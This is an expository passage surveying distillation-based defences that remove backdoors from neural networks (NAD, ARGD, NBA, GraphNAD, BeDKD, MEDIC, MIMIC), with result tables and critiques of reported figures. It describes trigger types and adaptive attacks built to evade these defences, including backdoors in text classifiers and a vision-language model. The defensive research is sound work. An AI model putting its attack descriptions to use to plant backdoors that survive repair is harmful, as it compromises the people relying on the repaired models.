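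Distillation can work even with a badly backdoored teacher when β is high. On ImageNet with a blended trigger, the teacher at a rate of 0.01 had an ASR of 95.82%. With a β of 8,000, the student had an ASR of 8.15% and an accuracy of 70.88%, about nine points below the teacher's. The student cannot have learned its resistance to the trigger from this teacher, which is further evidence that disruption accounts for much of the backdoor's removal.

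### The network under repair

Part of the accuracy that networks appear to lose under NAD is unrelated to the backdoor. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) applied BackdoorBench's defences to pairs of networks that shared a training recipe. One network in each pair had a backdoor, while its twin had been trained on at most ten poisoned images and did not respond to the trigger. In eleven runs with BadNets on CIFAR-10, NAD lowered accuracy by an average of 2.10 points in the poisoned networks but only 0.33 in the twins, so it does little harm to a healthy network in this setting. The remaining 1.77 points cannot be attributed solely to removing the backdoor, because the poisoned networks also started about two points less accurate than their twins.

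The starting accuracy matters because NAD tends to bring CIFAR-10 networks to a similar accuracy wherever they start. For WaNet and two other attacks, BackdoorBench's training schedule never lowers the learning rate, which leaves the networks under-trained. NAD raised the accuracy of the under-trained WaNet twins by 1.85 points. When Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule, NAD slightly lowered the accuracy instead. If a paper reports "no loss of accuracy" for an under-trained network, the reason may just be that the network needed more training.

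The learning-rate schedule also affected removal. When the learning rate was lowered in the usual way, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD all reduced the ASR of BadNets to 5% or less in every run. When it was not, they did so in 15 of 33 cases. On a different network that Xu and colleagues trained with their own code, the ASR was 48% after NAD and 37% after plain fine-tuning. Against four other attacks in BackdoorBench, including the blended trigger, the three defences succeeded in 1 of 69 cases in total.

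NAD was also designed for convolutional networks, and its attention maps differ from Transformer attention, which determines how much each part of the input draws on the others. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026), which describes a backdoor in a model that answers questions about images, applies NAD only to the image encoder because the method does not carry over directly to the language part. The ASR fell from 92.00% to 89.33%, while the score on GQA, a test of ordinary questions about images, fell more, from 60.45 to 57.17.

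## Matching relations between layers and using simulated triggers

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) compares the teacher and student one layer at a time and uses only clean images, which leave the backdoor mostly inactive. Some later methods also match how layers relate to one another, and some train the student on inputs meant to activate the backdoor.

### Relations between attention maps

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, keep NAD's teacher, a copy of the poisoned network fine-tuned on the clean subset. Their method, ARGD, describes each network's response to an image as a graph. Each node is the attention map of one group of layers, computed as the mean of the squared activations over the channels, so a WRN 16-1 has three nodes. An edge joins every pair of nodes, and its weight is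 the distance between the two maps after resizing:

E_ij = ‖T_i − T_j‖

T_i is the attention map of group i. ARGD adds three losses to the cross-entropy, all with the same weight:

- The node loss is the distance between the teacher's and student's normalised maps at the same layer, averaged over the layers. This is essentially NAD's loss.
- The edge loss is the squared difference between the teacher's and student's edge weights, averaged over all pairs of layers.
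- The embedding loss compares every student map with every teacher map, including maps from different layers. A small trainable part turns each map into a short vector, and the similarity of two vectors decides how much that pair of maps counts.

For one image with the BadNets trigger, the teacher's edge weights were 0.890 between the first two groups and 0.873 between the last two. A student repaired by NAD had weights of 0.984 and 0.734. ARGD's student was closer to the teacher on both, with weights of 0.913 and 0.794.

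The edge loss matters only because the student's maps never match the teacher's exactly. If they did, the edges would match too. When the maps of two layers are wrong in the same way, their errors largely cancel in the edge between them, so the edge loss mainly penalises errors that differ from layer to layer.

Xia and colleagues tested ARGD on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data as the clean subset. All figures are percentages.

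| Attack | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, NAD | ASR, ARGD | Clean accuracy, NAD → ARGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 4.56 | 3.29 | 2.10 | 77.98 → 79.81 |
| Trojan | 3.57 | 2.91 | 1.97 | 77.03 → 79.60 |
| Blend | 3.08 | 2.33 | 0.12 | 79.09 → 80.47 |
| Sinusoidal | 9.12 | 11.78 | 1.83 | 79.63 → 80.56 |
| Clean-label | 11.42 | 9.56 | 5.32 | 79.66 → 80.18 |
| Reflection | 5.96 | 4.02 | 3.12 | 80.87 → 81.67 |
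| Average | 6.29 | 5.65 | 2.41 | 79.04 → 80.38 |

ARGD did better than NAD on every attack and on both measures. The headline reduction in ASR of up to 94.85% is a relative figure for the blended trigger, where the ASR fell from 2.33% to 0.12%. The largest absolute gain was about ten percentage points, for the sinusoidal attack.

Fine-tuning had already removed most of these backdoors. It left an average ASR of 6%, compared with 37% in the original NAD experiments by Li and colleagues. Xia and colleagues gave the fine-tuned network ten extra rounds of training, which may explain part of the difference. Even without a backdoor, a ten-class network with 80% accuracy would have an ASR of about 2.2% if its errors were spread evenly across the classes. ARGD's average of 2.41% is close to that, so a better defence could hardly have lowered it further.

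The gain in accuracy is easier to interpret, especially when clean data are scarce. With 1% of the training data, NAD's students had an average accuracy of 64.06% and ARGD's 76.57%, and ARGD's ASR was also lower (3.58% against 6.38%). With 20%, the two methods' accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other. ARGD also worked better with poor teachers. When the teacher was a network trained from scratch on the clean subset (62% to 69% accuracy), NAD's students were about two points less accurate than their teachers, while ARGD's were seven to eight points more accurate.

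Adding the edge loss to the node loss gave most of the improvement, cutting the average ASR from 5.7% to 3.0%. Adding the embedding loss lowered it further to 2.4%. Each addition also raised accuracy slightly. Increasing the weight of NAD's loss usually lowers accuracy, so the edge loss seems to do more than strengthen the distillation.

### Gram matrices and changes between layers

An attention map shows where a layer responds but not which channels respond. Ying and Wu (2023), in *NBA*, keep the channels and discard the positions instead. For each layer, they compute a Gram matrix, which has one row and one column per channel:

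G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

F_ik is the activation of channel i at position k. The entry for channels i and j is large when both respond strongly at the same positions.

Matching Gram matrices removes a weakness of attention maps. In the two-channel example for NAD, the student's channels were (1, 1) and (0, 3), and the teacher's were (1, 1) and (0, 1). The student could match the teacher's attention map without lowering the 3. In the Gram matrix, the second channel has its own diagonal entry, which is 9 for the student and 1 for the teacher, and the student can correct it only by weakening that channel. The drawback is that swapping the two positions in every channel would leave the Gram matrix unchanged.

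NBA matches three things on clean images:

- L_gram is the squared difference between the teacher's and student's Gram matrices, summed over the layers.
- L_change compares how much the Gram matrix changes from one layer to the next in each network.
- L_output is the mismatch between the two networks' outputs, softened at a temperature of 5.

Ying and Wu combine them with fixed weights:

L_learn = 2.0 L_gram + 2.0 L_change + 0.1 L_output

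The formula for L_change subtracts neighbouring Gram matrices directly. In a WRN 16-1, the three groups have 16, 32 and 64 channels, so their matrices differ in size and the code must make them comparable before subtracting them.

It is doubtful that the three losses remove different parts of the backdoor. Used alone, each left an average ASR of 3.1% to 3.4%. Every pair did worse, leaving 3.9% to 4.6%, while all three together left 2.55%. If each loss removed a different part, pairs should have done better than single losses, so much of this variation may be chance. The effect on accuracy is clearer. L_output alone gave 79.4%, while every setting with a Gram-based loss gave at least 82%.

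Like NAD's loss, these losses do not act directly on a channel that stays at zero on clean images in both networks.

### Simulated triggers

NBA tries to reach such channels by changing the student's inputs. It alters each clean image x by a small amount δ, chosen to increase the student's classification error as much as possible:

max over δ of L_CE(S(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ < ε

S is the student, y is the correct label and ε limits the size of the change. The altered image is an adversarial example, and no particular wrong class is specified. The student then receives x + δ while the teacher receives the clean x, and the student has to match the teacher's Gram matrices, changes and outputs as before. Ying and Wu call this the unlearning loss and add it at half weight:

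L = L_CE + L_learn + 0.5 L_unlearn

A backdoor makes it easier to find a δ that causes an error. Activating the features that respond to the trigger pushes almost any image toward the target class, whereas in a clean network the easiest way to cause an error differs from image to image. The most efficient δ therefore often partly activates those features. The altered image then produces a response that the clean image did not, and the loss can suppress that response.

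Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, found evidence for this on CIFAR-10. In networks with a WaNet backdoor, more than 40% of adversarial examples were classified as the target class, whichever class that was. A clean network spread them evenly over the wrong classes. Adversarial examples from the backdoored network also had features closer to those of triggered images. The average distance in the last convolutional layer was 15.9, compared with 48.1 for adversarial examples from a clean network. For a blended trigger, the distances were 75.1 and 124.2.

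NBA's ablation separates the effect of simulated triggers from that of the new losses. The table gives percentages averaged over six attacks.

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.57 | 81.08 |
| Fine-tuning | 7.45 | 80.07 |
| NAD | 4.68 | 80.17 |
| ARGD | 2.77 | 80.28 |
| NBA, clean images only | 2.55 | 83.91 |
| NBA, simulated triggers only | 0.53 | 77.24 |
| NBA, both | 1.52 | 81.14 |
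| NBA, both, with real triggers instead of simulated ones | 1.38 | 80.89 |

With clean images only, NBA removed about as much of the backdoor as ARGD and kept more accuracy. Adding the simulated triggers reduced the ASR by another percentage point but lowered accuracy by nearly three points. The full method's largest gain over ARGD was on the clean-label attack, where its ASR was 1.71%, compared with 5.13% for ARGD. On the blended trigger, its accuracy was 80.13%, a point lower than both NAD's and ARGD's. With only 1% of the training data, ARGD did better overall.

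A clean network with 77% accuracy would normally have an ASR higher than 0.53%, since evenly spread errors would put about 2.5% of the other images in the target class. The unlearning loss may have taught the student to avoid that class, since many adversarial examples fall into it and the loss pushes the student away from it each time. Accuracy on clean images of the target class would show whether this happened.

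Replacing the simulated triggers with the attacker's real ones barely helped. Ying and Wu conclude that the simulated triggers are good enough and that a defender doesn't need to reconstruct the real one. That may be right, but the other losses left so little of the backdoor that even a perfect imitation had little to remove. A test on backdoors that survive L_learn would be more informative.

Simulated triggers can also work without a teacher. Mu and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial examples with the correct labels, then on clean images. This reduced the ASR to between 0.5% and 1.4% across five attacks and kept accuracy at 93% to 94%. On the same networks, NAD reduced the ASR to between 1.6% and 8.4% and lost more accuracy for four of the five attacks. However, Mu and colleagues adjusted the size of the adversarial changes for each attack, which a defender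 who does not know the attack cannot do.

### When the imitation fails

A simulated trigger can resemble the real one only if the limit on δ allows it. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* that if the real trigger is within this limit, the ASR cannot exceed the share of images that some allowed change can push into a wrong class. Making the network resist all such changes would therefore remove the backdoor. A faint pattern over the whole image may fall within the limit, but a bright sticker does not if each pixel may change by only 8 of 255 brightness levels.

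Even within the limit, many adversarial examples have nothing to do with the backdoor. Wei and colleagues point out that a trigger that still works after the repair must lead the original and repaired networks to the same wrong class, so they train only against examples that do this. NBA doesn't select examples this way, and some of its accuracy loss may come from learning to resist unrelated changes.

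The kind of change matters as much as its size. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, trained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 data while altering the images adversarially. Small changes to pixel values cut the ASR of a blended trigger from 98.5% to 4.6%, but left that of a BadNets patch at 100% even when each pixel could change by 12 brightness levels. Shifting pixels slightly from their positions cut the patch's ASR to 3.0% but did not work well against the blended trigger. These networks were trained on poisoned examples throughout, which makes the task harder than repair. Still, a defender who does not know the trigger may have to simulate more than one kind. Combining both kinds of change reduced the average ASR over seven attacks to 2.4%, but also reduced accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%.

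The tendency of adversarial examples to land in the target class also weakens when there are many classes. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), which examines networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, reports that on CIFAR-100 only 0.2% of adversarial examples reached the target class of a blended backdoor, and 1.9% to 4.1% reached that of WaNet. With 100 classes, chance alone would give about 1%. The examples that reached WaNet's target class changed the middle layers in much the same direction as the real trigger. Those that reached BadNets' target class did not, which fits the idea that a search limited to invisible changes finds invisible triggers.

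NBA reduced the ASR of BadNets to 1.16%, even though BadNets uses a visible patch as its trigger. The other losses may account for most of this reduction, since NAD and ARGD also removed most of the backdoor. A separate ablation for each attack would show which attacks the simulated triggers help against.

### Attention matching on graphs

Graph neural networks classify graphs such as molecules, in which nodes stand for atoms and edges for bonds. The trigger is usually a small subgraph that the attacker inserts. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, adapted attention matching to these networks in a method called GraphNAD. Its attention map has one value per node instead of one per image position:

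A(F) = (D / max D) Σ_i |F_i|²

F_i holds the activations of channel i, and D is each node's degree (its number of edges). The degree is the same for teacher and student, so this factor only makes mismatches at well-connected nodes count more.

GraphNAD also matches relations between layers. It subtracts the features of one layer from those of another, normalises the difference, and compares the distribution of the results in teacher and student using the sliced Wasserstein distance. This distance projects the values onto many directions and calculates, for each direction, how far one set of numbers would have to move to become the other. The student only has to match the overall distribution, not the position of each value. Both losses are added to the cross-entropy with a weight of 1.

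The defender needs clean graphs amounting to 3% of the data set, or about 33 graphs for PROTEINS, a collection of 1,113 protein structures. With this amount, Zhang and colleagues reduced the ASR from 43–100% to 0.5–3.5% across all twelve combinations of four data sets and three attacks. Clean accuracy changed little in most cases but fell by 5.7 points in one. Plain distillation left an ASR of 41% on PROTEINS for the same type of network, even with 5% clean data.

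The ASR on PROTEINS, about 1.5%, is surprisingly low. The task has two classes, and the repaired networks have an accuracy of 69% to 73%. If they made errors equally often in both classes, they would assign more than a quarter of the triggered proteins to the target class even without a backdoor. The repaired networks must therefore be biased against the target class, at least when the trigger is present. This bias stops the attack but may not restore the network's normal behaviour.

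In a test of the relation and attention losses, fine-tuning with neither left an attack success rate of 38.7%. The rate was 10.3% with the relation loss alone, 3.6% with the attention loss alone, and 0.6% with both. Accuracy was about 90% with either loss and 97.5% with both. Zhang and colleagues credit the relation loss with preserving accuracy, but accuracy with that loss alone was 90.0%, slightly below the 91.2% without it, so it improved accuracy only when combined with the attention loss.

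Clean graphs from another source were a partial substitute. For AIDS, a dataset of molecules, clean graphs from two other chemical datasets left an ASR of at most 1% for two of the attacks. The third attack had an ASR of 18% with one dataset and 8% with the other. Accuracy ranged from 81% to 96%, compared with at least 97% using clean graphs from AIDS itself.

Zhang and colleagues also built an adaptive attack by training the trigger so that the backdoored network's attention maps resemble those of a clean one. GraphNAD still reduced the ASR to between 0% and 7.9%. Accuracy fell by 10 points on PROTEINS and 12 on COLLAB, a set of collaboration networks, though the researchers describe the loss as minimal. The attack targeted only the attention loss, so an attacker who also imitates the relations between layers might do better. GraphNAD works on whole graphs, and extending it to classifying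 single nodes remains an open problem.

### A penalty on poisoned text

A defender who has the poisoned training data can look for real triggers instead of simulating them. *BeDKD* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) does this for text classifiers. It matches the softened outputs and the last hidden state (the final activations before the output) rather than intermediate feature maps, so it is only partly a feature distillation method.

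1. The defender copies the poisoned network and trains the copy on clean texts with deliberately wrong labels. A distillation loss keeps its outputs and last hidden state close to the original's. The copy loses the ordinary task but largely keeps the backdoor.
2. The defender runs both networks on the training set. On ordinary texts their predictions now differ, while on poisoned texts both still choose the attacker's class. If the average difference in class probabilities is below 0.1, the text counts as suspect. The defender collects 32 such texts.
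3. A second copy of the poisoned network becomes the student, and the unchanged poisoned network is the teacher. On clean texts, the student minimises a weighted sum of the cross-entropy and the mismatch with the teacher. On suspect texts, it maximises the same sum, which drives it away from both the attacker's label and the teacher's response. The two kinds of training alternate for 50 rounds.

The penalty discourages the student from predicting the attacker's class but does not indicate the correct one. With only two classes, avoiding one means predicting the other, but with more, the student could avoid the attacker's class and still predict a wrong one.

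BeDKD used 320 clean texts per class. It reduced the average ASR over six attacks from 96% to 1.8% on SST2 (film reviews), from 98% to 1.3% on OLID (offensive posts) and from 99% to 0.8% on AGNews (news topics). Average accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The triggers included rare words, a poetic style and paraphrasing by a language model. BeDKD also worked on OLID with clean texts from other sources, leaving an average ASR of 1.0% with posts from another collection and 1.5% with texts written by GPT-4o.

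The poisoned examples and the penalty are both necessary. On SST2, plain distillation from the poisoned teacher left an average ASR of 93%. This is consistent with the finding that many artificial triggers fail to pass through clean data, because here the student starts with the backdoor. Adding the suspect texts to plain distillation reduced the average ASR to 43%, and the full method reduced it to 1.8%.

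The weak point is the search for suspect texts. On SST2 it found every text with a rare-word trigger, but it missed half of those with a poetic-style trigger and wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the clean texts. At these rates, if 10% of the training set is poisoned with the poetic style, about a fifth of the suspects are clean. If only 1% is poisoned, about three-quarters would be clean, and the penalty would mostly apply to clean texts. Wu, Peng and colleagues varied the poisoned share only between 5% and 10%.

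## MEDIC and MIMIC: copying only the important features

NAD and most methods derived from it repair the poisoned network itself, so part of the backdoor may remain. *MEDIC* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a clone, which has the same architecture as the poisoned network but starts from random weights. The clone learns from the poisoned network's activations on a small clean subset, and importance weights determine which activations it has to copy for each image.

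### The clone loss

MEDIC treats every entry in a feature map as a separate neuron. Because the architectures match, each neuron in the clone has exactly one counterpart in the poisoned network. The clone loss compares them in pairs:

L_clone = average over x of Σ_i w_i(x) ((f_i(x) − c_i(x)) / σ_i)²

Here f_i(x) is the activation of neuron i in the poisoned network for the clean image x, c_i(x) is the activation of its counterpart in the clone, and w_i(x) is the importance weight. The standard deviation σ_i measures how much f_i varies across clean images. The total loss also includes the cross-entropy with the true labels:

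L = L_CE + λ L_clone

Xu, Tao and colleagues set λ to 10 and train the clone for 60 passes through the clean subset.

Dividing by σ_i puts all neurons on the same scale. If one neuron has a standard deviation of 10 and another 0.1, a mismatch of 1 adds 0.01 to the loss for the first neuron and 100 for the second, before the importance weights apply. This loss uses variance only for scaling, whereas RobustKD penalises it.

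The scaling is risky because a neuron that responds only to the trigger hardly varies on clean images. Its σ_i is therefore small, and the loss magnifies even its faintest fluctuations. If those fluctuations reflect a slight resemblance between a clean image and the trigger, copying them could teach the clone to recognise the trigger, which the importance weights have to prevent.

### Importance weights as a soft mask

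A neuron gets a large weight for an image only if it is unusually active on that image and also affects the classification. The activation score measures how far the neuron is from its average μ_i over clean images:

a(x) = softmax(τ |f(x) − μ| / σ)

The impact score uses the gradient of the classification loss ℓ, which measures how much a small change in the neuron would change the loss. Multiplying by σ_i makes the gradients of different neurons comparable:

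b(x) = softmax(τ g(x)), with g_i = σ_i ∂ℓ/∂f_i

Each set of scores adds up to 1, and the temperature τ controls how uneven they are. The weight is the geometric mean of the two scores:

w_i(x) = √(a_i(x) · b_i(x))

A neuron with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets a weight of 0.3, while a neuron with two scores of 0.5 gets 0.5. An ordinary average would be 0.5 in both cases. The geometric mean therefore favours neurons that score reasonably well on both, and a neuron that scores zero on either one gets no weight.

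The weights act as a soft mask that changes from image to image. A channel might respond both to the yellow of warning signs and to the attacker's yellow square. On a warning sign, that channel is active and useful, so the clone copies it. On a stop sign, it is probably neither active nor useful, so the clone can largely ignore it.

The impact score has to provide most of the protection against a neuron reserved for the trigger. The activation score divides by σ_i, so a tiny fluctuation in a neuron that barely varies can score as highly as a strong response elsewhere. The impact score multiplies by σ_i, so such a neuron counts for less.

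The published formula may not provide this protection. When the poisoned network correctly and confidently classifies a clean image, all the gradients are close to zero. At τ = 5, a gradient of 0.01 gets a score only about 5% higher than a gradient of zero, so the impact score barely distinguishes between neurons unless the code rescales the gradients first. The formula also keeps the gradient's sign, which would give the lowest scores to neurons that support the correct answer. Since Xu, Tao and colleagues say they use the gradient's magnitude, the code presumably drops the sign.

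### The temperature

Raising the temperature in MEDIC concentrates the weight on fewer neurons. This is the opposite of its effect in ordinary distillation, because MEDIC multiplies by the temperature instead of dividing by it.

If three neurons have activations 3, 2 and 0 standard deviations from their averages, then at τ = 0 each has an activation score of 0.33, and the clone has to copy them all equally. At τ = 1 the scores are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. At τ = 5 they are 0.993, 0.007 and almost zero, so the temperature τ acts as a soft threshold.

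Raising τ from 0 to 5 lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 70% and clean accuracy by up to 4%. When all neurons were weighted equally, the average ASR was 36%, compared with 8% to 9% for the full method, so starting from random weights is not enough to remove the backdoor.

A higher temperature can also weaken the copying as a whole. The combined weights add up to 1 only when the two scores match for every neuron. If two neurons have activation scores of 0.9 and 0.1 but impact scores of 0.1 and 0.9, each gets a weight of 0.3, and the total is 0.6. The labels then have more influence on the clone's training, which could lower the ASR even if the choice of neurons were poor. Wang and Zhao saw a similar effect when they reduced the teacher's share of the loss.

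Tests with different values of λ suggest that the choice of neurons matters too. Raising λ alone increased both clean accuracy and ASR, as expected from stronger copying. Raising both λ and τ gave higher accuracy and a lower ASR. On the clean-label attack, using both scores gave a better trade-off between accuracy and ASR than using only one.

Xu, Tao and colleagues set τ so that the clone's clean accuracy was close to that of the other defences they compared. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can also use clean accuracy to set τ, as with NAD's β. The right value depends on the architecture, since MobileNet lost accuracy faster than the other networks they tried. The released code, *MEDIC* by qiulingxu (2023), uses τ = 5 in its example.

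### Why copying activations needs less data

Training a new network on 2,500 images would normally give poor accuracy. Copying activations helps because an image's activations provide far more information than its label. On CIFAR-10, a network has ten outputs per image, so 2,500 images give 25,000 numbers to match. The last group of layers in a WRN 16-1 has 4,096 activations per image, which gives over ten million numbers to match. Many of these activations are correlated, but they still constrain the clone much more than the outputs do.

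Xu, Tao and colleagues turn this idea into a bound on how much worse the new network does than the original on unseen clean images. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the difference in loss is at most

D + 2R + 3√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

D is the difference in loss on the clean subset, and n is the number of images in it. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions a training method can produce are able to fit random labels. A method that can fit almost anything has a high R and needs more data. For 2,500 images and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.08.

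Output distillation and cloning have the same n, and both can bring D close to zero, so any difference between their bounds comes from R. Output distillation limits R by making the new network's outputs match the original's. Cloning also matches the activations, which gives a second limit on R, and the lower of the two limits applies. The bound for cloning is therefore never higher than the bound for output distillation, as long as the clone's outputs match the original's as closely as a distilled network's do.

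A method with a tighter bound on its loss of accuracy can still lose more than a method with a looser one. The proof also uses a two-layer network, though Xu, Tao and colleagues argue that it extends to deeper ones. It assumes that the clone matches every neuron, whereas the importance weights free the clone from matching most of them. The experimental evidence is more direct. With only 2% of the CIFAR-10 training data, cloning lost almost no accuracy, while output distillation and training from scratch lost a lot.

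The bound concerns accuracy on clean images, so it doesn't imply that the backdoor will disappear. To analyse backdoor removal, Xu, Tao and colleagues use a much simpler network, which chooses class A if a weighted sum of two features is positive and class B otherwise. On clean images of A, the strong feature z₁ is between 0.1 and 1, and the weak feature z₂ is between 0 and 0.1. On images of B, both have the opposite sign.

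Suppose the poisoned network computes z₁ − 0.5z₂, and the trigger sets z₂ to 3. The network classifies every clean image correctly, but the trigger lowers the sum by 1.5 and makes the network classify every A as a B. Fine-tuning starts with the weight of −0.5 and may leave it negative, because z₂ is so small on clean images that it hardly affects the loss. A clone starts with a weight of zero, and training on the labels raises it because z₂ always has the same sign as the correct answer. The trigger then pushes the sum towards A.

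The guarantee holds only if λ is small enough, because copying the poisoned network pulls the weight back towards −0.5. A new start therefore helps only if the labels outweigh the copying for the features the backdoor uses.

### Results on nine attacks

Xu, Tao and colleagues compared MEDIC with five other defences against nine attacks. They tested seven of the attacks on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training data as the clean subset. For the other two, they used larger collections of street images and a clean subset of 0.5%. These two were the polygon attack, which pastes a coloured shape onto traffic signs, and the filter attack, which changes the look of the whole image.

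The table shows the average ASR over five runs, in per cent, for MEDIC and three of the other defences. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removes neurons whose behaviour changes sharply when their weights change slightly.

| Attack | Before | Fine-tuning | NAD | ANP | MEDIC | Clean accuracy, before → MEDIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label | 100.0 | 89.2 | 95.9 | 69.9 | 16.8 | 88.5 → 85.3 |
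| Sinusoidal | 94.5 | 68.3 | 55.8 | 73.9 | 1.5 | 86.9 → 84.4 |
| BadNets | 100.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 88.9 → 84.2 |
| Reflection | 34.2 | 7.6 | 8.7 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 84.3 → 83.5 |
| Warp | 96.5 | 13.2 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 3.7 | 86.2 → 85.2 |
| Polygon | 99.9 | 60.4 | 19.4 | 47.3 | 13.2 | 99.7 → 98.9 |
| Filter | 100.0 | 62.0 | 47.9 | 19.5 | 17.8 | 99.7 → 98.6 |
| Adaptive, natural objects | 79.3 | 37.1 | 38.0 | 33.4 | 7.1 | 83.0 → 79.7 |
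| Adaptive, optimised trigger | 98.5 | 94.9 | 58.5 | 24.4 | 4.3 | 85.9 → 84.2 |
| Average | 89.2 | 48.4 | 37.0 | 31.3 | 8.2 | 89.2 → 87.1 |

MEDIC reduced the ASR by an average of 81.0 points, compared with 52.2 for NAD. The published averages are 79.5 and 47.4, which match the individual results only without the warp attack. MEDIC's average accuracy was about the same as NAD's (87.1% against 86.7%), so its larger reduction in ASR did not come from damaging the network more. ANP, the strongest of the other defences on ASR, lost about twice as much accuracy as MEDIC.

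MEDIC has little or no advantage on easy backdoors. Fine-tuning alone cut the ASR of BadNets to 3.2%, slightly below MEDIC's 3.6%, and ANP did better than MEDIC on both BadNets and the reflection attack. The reflection backdoor was already weak, and NAD, ANP and MEDIC were within three points of one another on the warp attack. Xu, Tao and colleagues explain that when a small change can remove a backdoor, it is better to change the network as little as possible. They argue that the hard cases matter more because an attacker would choose a backdoor that resists removal.

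MEDIC was least effective against the clean-label and filter backdoors, leaving an ASR of about 17% to 18%. Increasing the clean data from 5% to 10% of the training set lowered the clean-label attack's ASR from 16.8% to 6.9% without changing accuracy.

### Backdoors trained with data augmentation

NAD left an ASR of 95.9% on the clean-label attack, although Li and colleagues had reported 9.18% for the same kind of attack. The main difference seems to be how the attacker trained the network. When planting the backdoor, Xu, Tao and colleagues used data augmentation, which randomly resizes and crops the training images. They also tested three attacks without it. The table shows the ASR in per cent after each defence, first for a backdoor trained without augmentation, then for one trained with it.

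| Attack | Fine-tuning | NAD | MEDIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label | 11.6 → 89.2 | 8.2 → 95.9 | 5.1 → 16.8 |
| Sinusoidal | 3.5 → 68.3 | 4.7 → 55.8 | 5.1 → 1.5 |
| BadNets | 3.2 → 3.2 | 4.1 → 3.0 | 3.6 → 3.6 |

Without augmentation, NAD reduced the clean-label ASR to 8.2%, close to the original result. The clean accuracy of the poisoned networks also suggests that Li and colleagues trained theirs without augmentation. Their network had an accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 83.2% for the network trained without augmentation and 88.5% for the one trained with it.

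Augmentation probably makes a backdoor harder to remove because the network learns to respond to the trigger at different sizes and positions. The defences also augment their clean images. Li and colleagues suggest that this alone can weaken a backdoor when an altered image happens to resemble the trigger. For example, shifting an image leaves black edges that can resemble a black-and-white patch, so the network is trained on something like the trigger with the correct label. A backdoor that was itself trained with augmentation is less likely to be weakened this way.

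Other differences may contribute. For example, the released code poisons 15% of the data for the clean-label attack, while Li and colleagues poisoned 8%. Augmentation made no difference for BadNets, so it does not make every backdoor hard to remove.

NAD still works against some backdoors. In *TARE*, Xu and colleagues planted 14 backdoors in CIFAR-10 networks and counted 13 as removed by NAD. The remaining ASR averaged 2.2% and was 13.8% in the worst case. A defender who does not know how the attacker trained the network cannot tell whether NAD will remove the backdoor.

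Without augmentation, MEDIC also loses most of its advantage. On the sinusoidal attack it left a slightly higher ASR than fine-tuning or NAD, and its accuracy was more than two points lower. MEDIC uses averages and standard deviations from clean images, so it may work less well when the defender's augmented images differ from the ones the network was trained on.

### Adaptive attacks on MEDIC

An attacker who knows about MEDIC could build the backdoor from features that the clone is likely to copy. One such adaptive attack uses natural objects from two existing classes as the trigger, so both objects also occur in clean images. MEDIC cut this attack's ASR from 79.3% to 7.1%. Xu, Tao and colleagues reason that the clone learns to recognise the objects but not to connect them with the target class, because classifying clean images of that class does not depend on them.

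The other attack optimises the trigger to make the clone loss as large as possible, so it strongly activates the neurons to which MEDIC assigns high importance. MEDIC still reduced the ASR from 98.5% to 4.3%, while NAD left 58.5%, with large differences between runs. The clone copies the important neurons, but its training data doesn't contain the trigger, so no example links this unusual pattern of activity to the target class.

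MEDIC also lowered the success rate of an attack that trains the poisoned network to give clean and triggered images similar activations in every layer. The rate fell from 97.3% to 2.7% after MEDIC, compared with 68.9% after ANP and 74.0% after NAD.

These are good results, but a backdoor designed to pass from teacher to student would be a harder test. MEDIC trains a new network on a poisoned teacher's features, which is the situation that CKD and the latent backdoor attack exploit. Neither was among the nine attacks tested. Lee and colleagues' natural patterns would also be a useful test, because clean images of the target class can support them, so the explanation for MEDIC's success with natural objects would not apply.

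### MIMIC and pre-trained encoders

MEDIC needs labels for both its cross-entropy and its impact score. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to networks trained without labels. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and other people train classifiers on these features for their own tasks. A backdoored encoder turns triggered images into features that these classifiers assign to the attacker's class. The defender has to repair the encoder without knowing which tasks it will be used for.

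Their method, MIMIC, also trains a new network of the same architecture from random weights, with the poisoned encoder as its teacher. It chooses which layers to copy most closely, instead of which neurons, and uses the same choice for every image. The loss has three parts:

L = L_0 + λ₁L_1 + λ₂L_2

- L_0 is the cosine distance between the final features of the two encoders, which depends on their direction but not their length.
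- L_1 is a contrastive loss, which teaches the student to give altered versions of the same image similar features and different images different ones.
- L_2 compares the attention maps of the two encoders in the same way as NAD, but each layer has its own weight β_l.

The layer weights come from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

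I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

H(X) is the entropy of X, a measure of its uncertainty, and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. MIMIC trains a small network to estimate the mutual information m_l between the output of each layer and the encoder's final features on clean images. It then computes the weights as

β_l = α_0 + α_1 (m_l − average of m) / (standard deviation of m)

For example, if four layers have estimates of 1, 2, 3 and 6, with α_0 = 1 and α_1 = 0.3, their weights are 0.68, 0.84, 1.00 and 1.48. The layer that shares the most information with the final features gets the largest weight.

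Han, Sun and colleagues believe that the useful knowledge in a poisoned encoder gathers in its last layers. They prove that mutual information with the final features never decreases from one layer to the next. But this is true of any network in which each layer uses only the previous layer's output, with or without a backdoor, so the theorem doesn't show where the backdoor is.

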